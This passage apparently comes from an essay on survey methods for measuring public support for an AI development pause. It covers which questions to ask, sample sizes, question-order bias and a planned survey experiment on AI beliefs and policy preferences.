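| How likely would it be under mandatory standards? | Expected effect of the main alternative |
| What would you and others lose during a pause? | Expected cost (C) |
| Would you choose a pause, standards or no new rules? | Policy preference |
| How much would this affect your vote? | Salience |

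Researchers have already tried parts of this. Respondents to the Harvard survey were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are a good measure of p0. A second question about the risk under a pause would have measured p1.

A pollster could use all the answers to identify people who think the risk exceeds what they would tolerate, expect a pause to reduce it much more than standards would, and see little downside to pausing. If most of them still chose standards, their views would be inconsistent. If most chose a pause, people with different beliefs about the risk, how much a pause would reduce it, or its downsides would account for the low national support. If a quarter of a random sample of 2,000 fit the description, those 500 people would be enough to estimate the group's support for a pause to within about 4 percentage points.

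Asking about risk and policy in the same interview can bias the answers. A respondent who has just said that he would accept a 1 percent risk but believes the risk is 10 percent may choose a pause to avoid looking inconsistent. Pollsters could test for this by asking a random half of the sample about policy first and comparing the two groups. Interviewing everyone again a few months later would show whether their answers last.

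To establish cause, researchers would also have to change some people's beliefs and see whether their policy choices changed too. A survey experiment titled *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which Cornell University's research integrity office approved in June 2026, may do something like this. The researchers planned to recruit 1,500 participants and randomly assign 250 to each main group. If about 30 percent of one group wanted a halt, an experiment with groups of that size could reliably detect a difference of roughly 12 percentage points in another group, but would often miss a smaller one.
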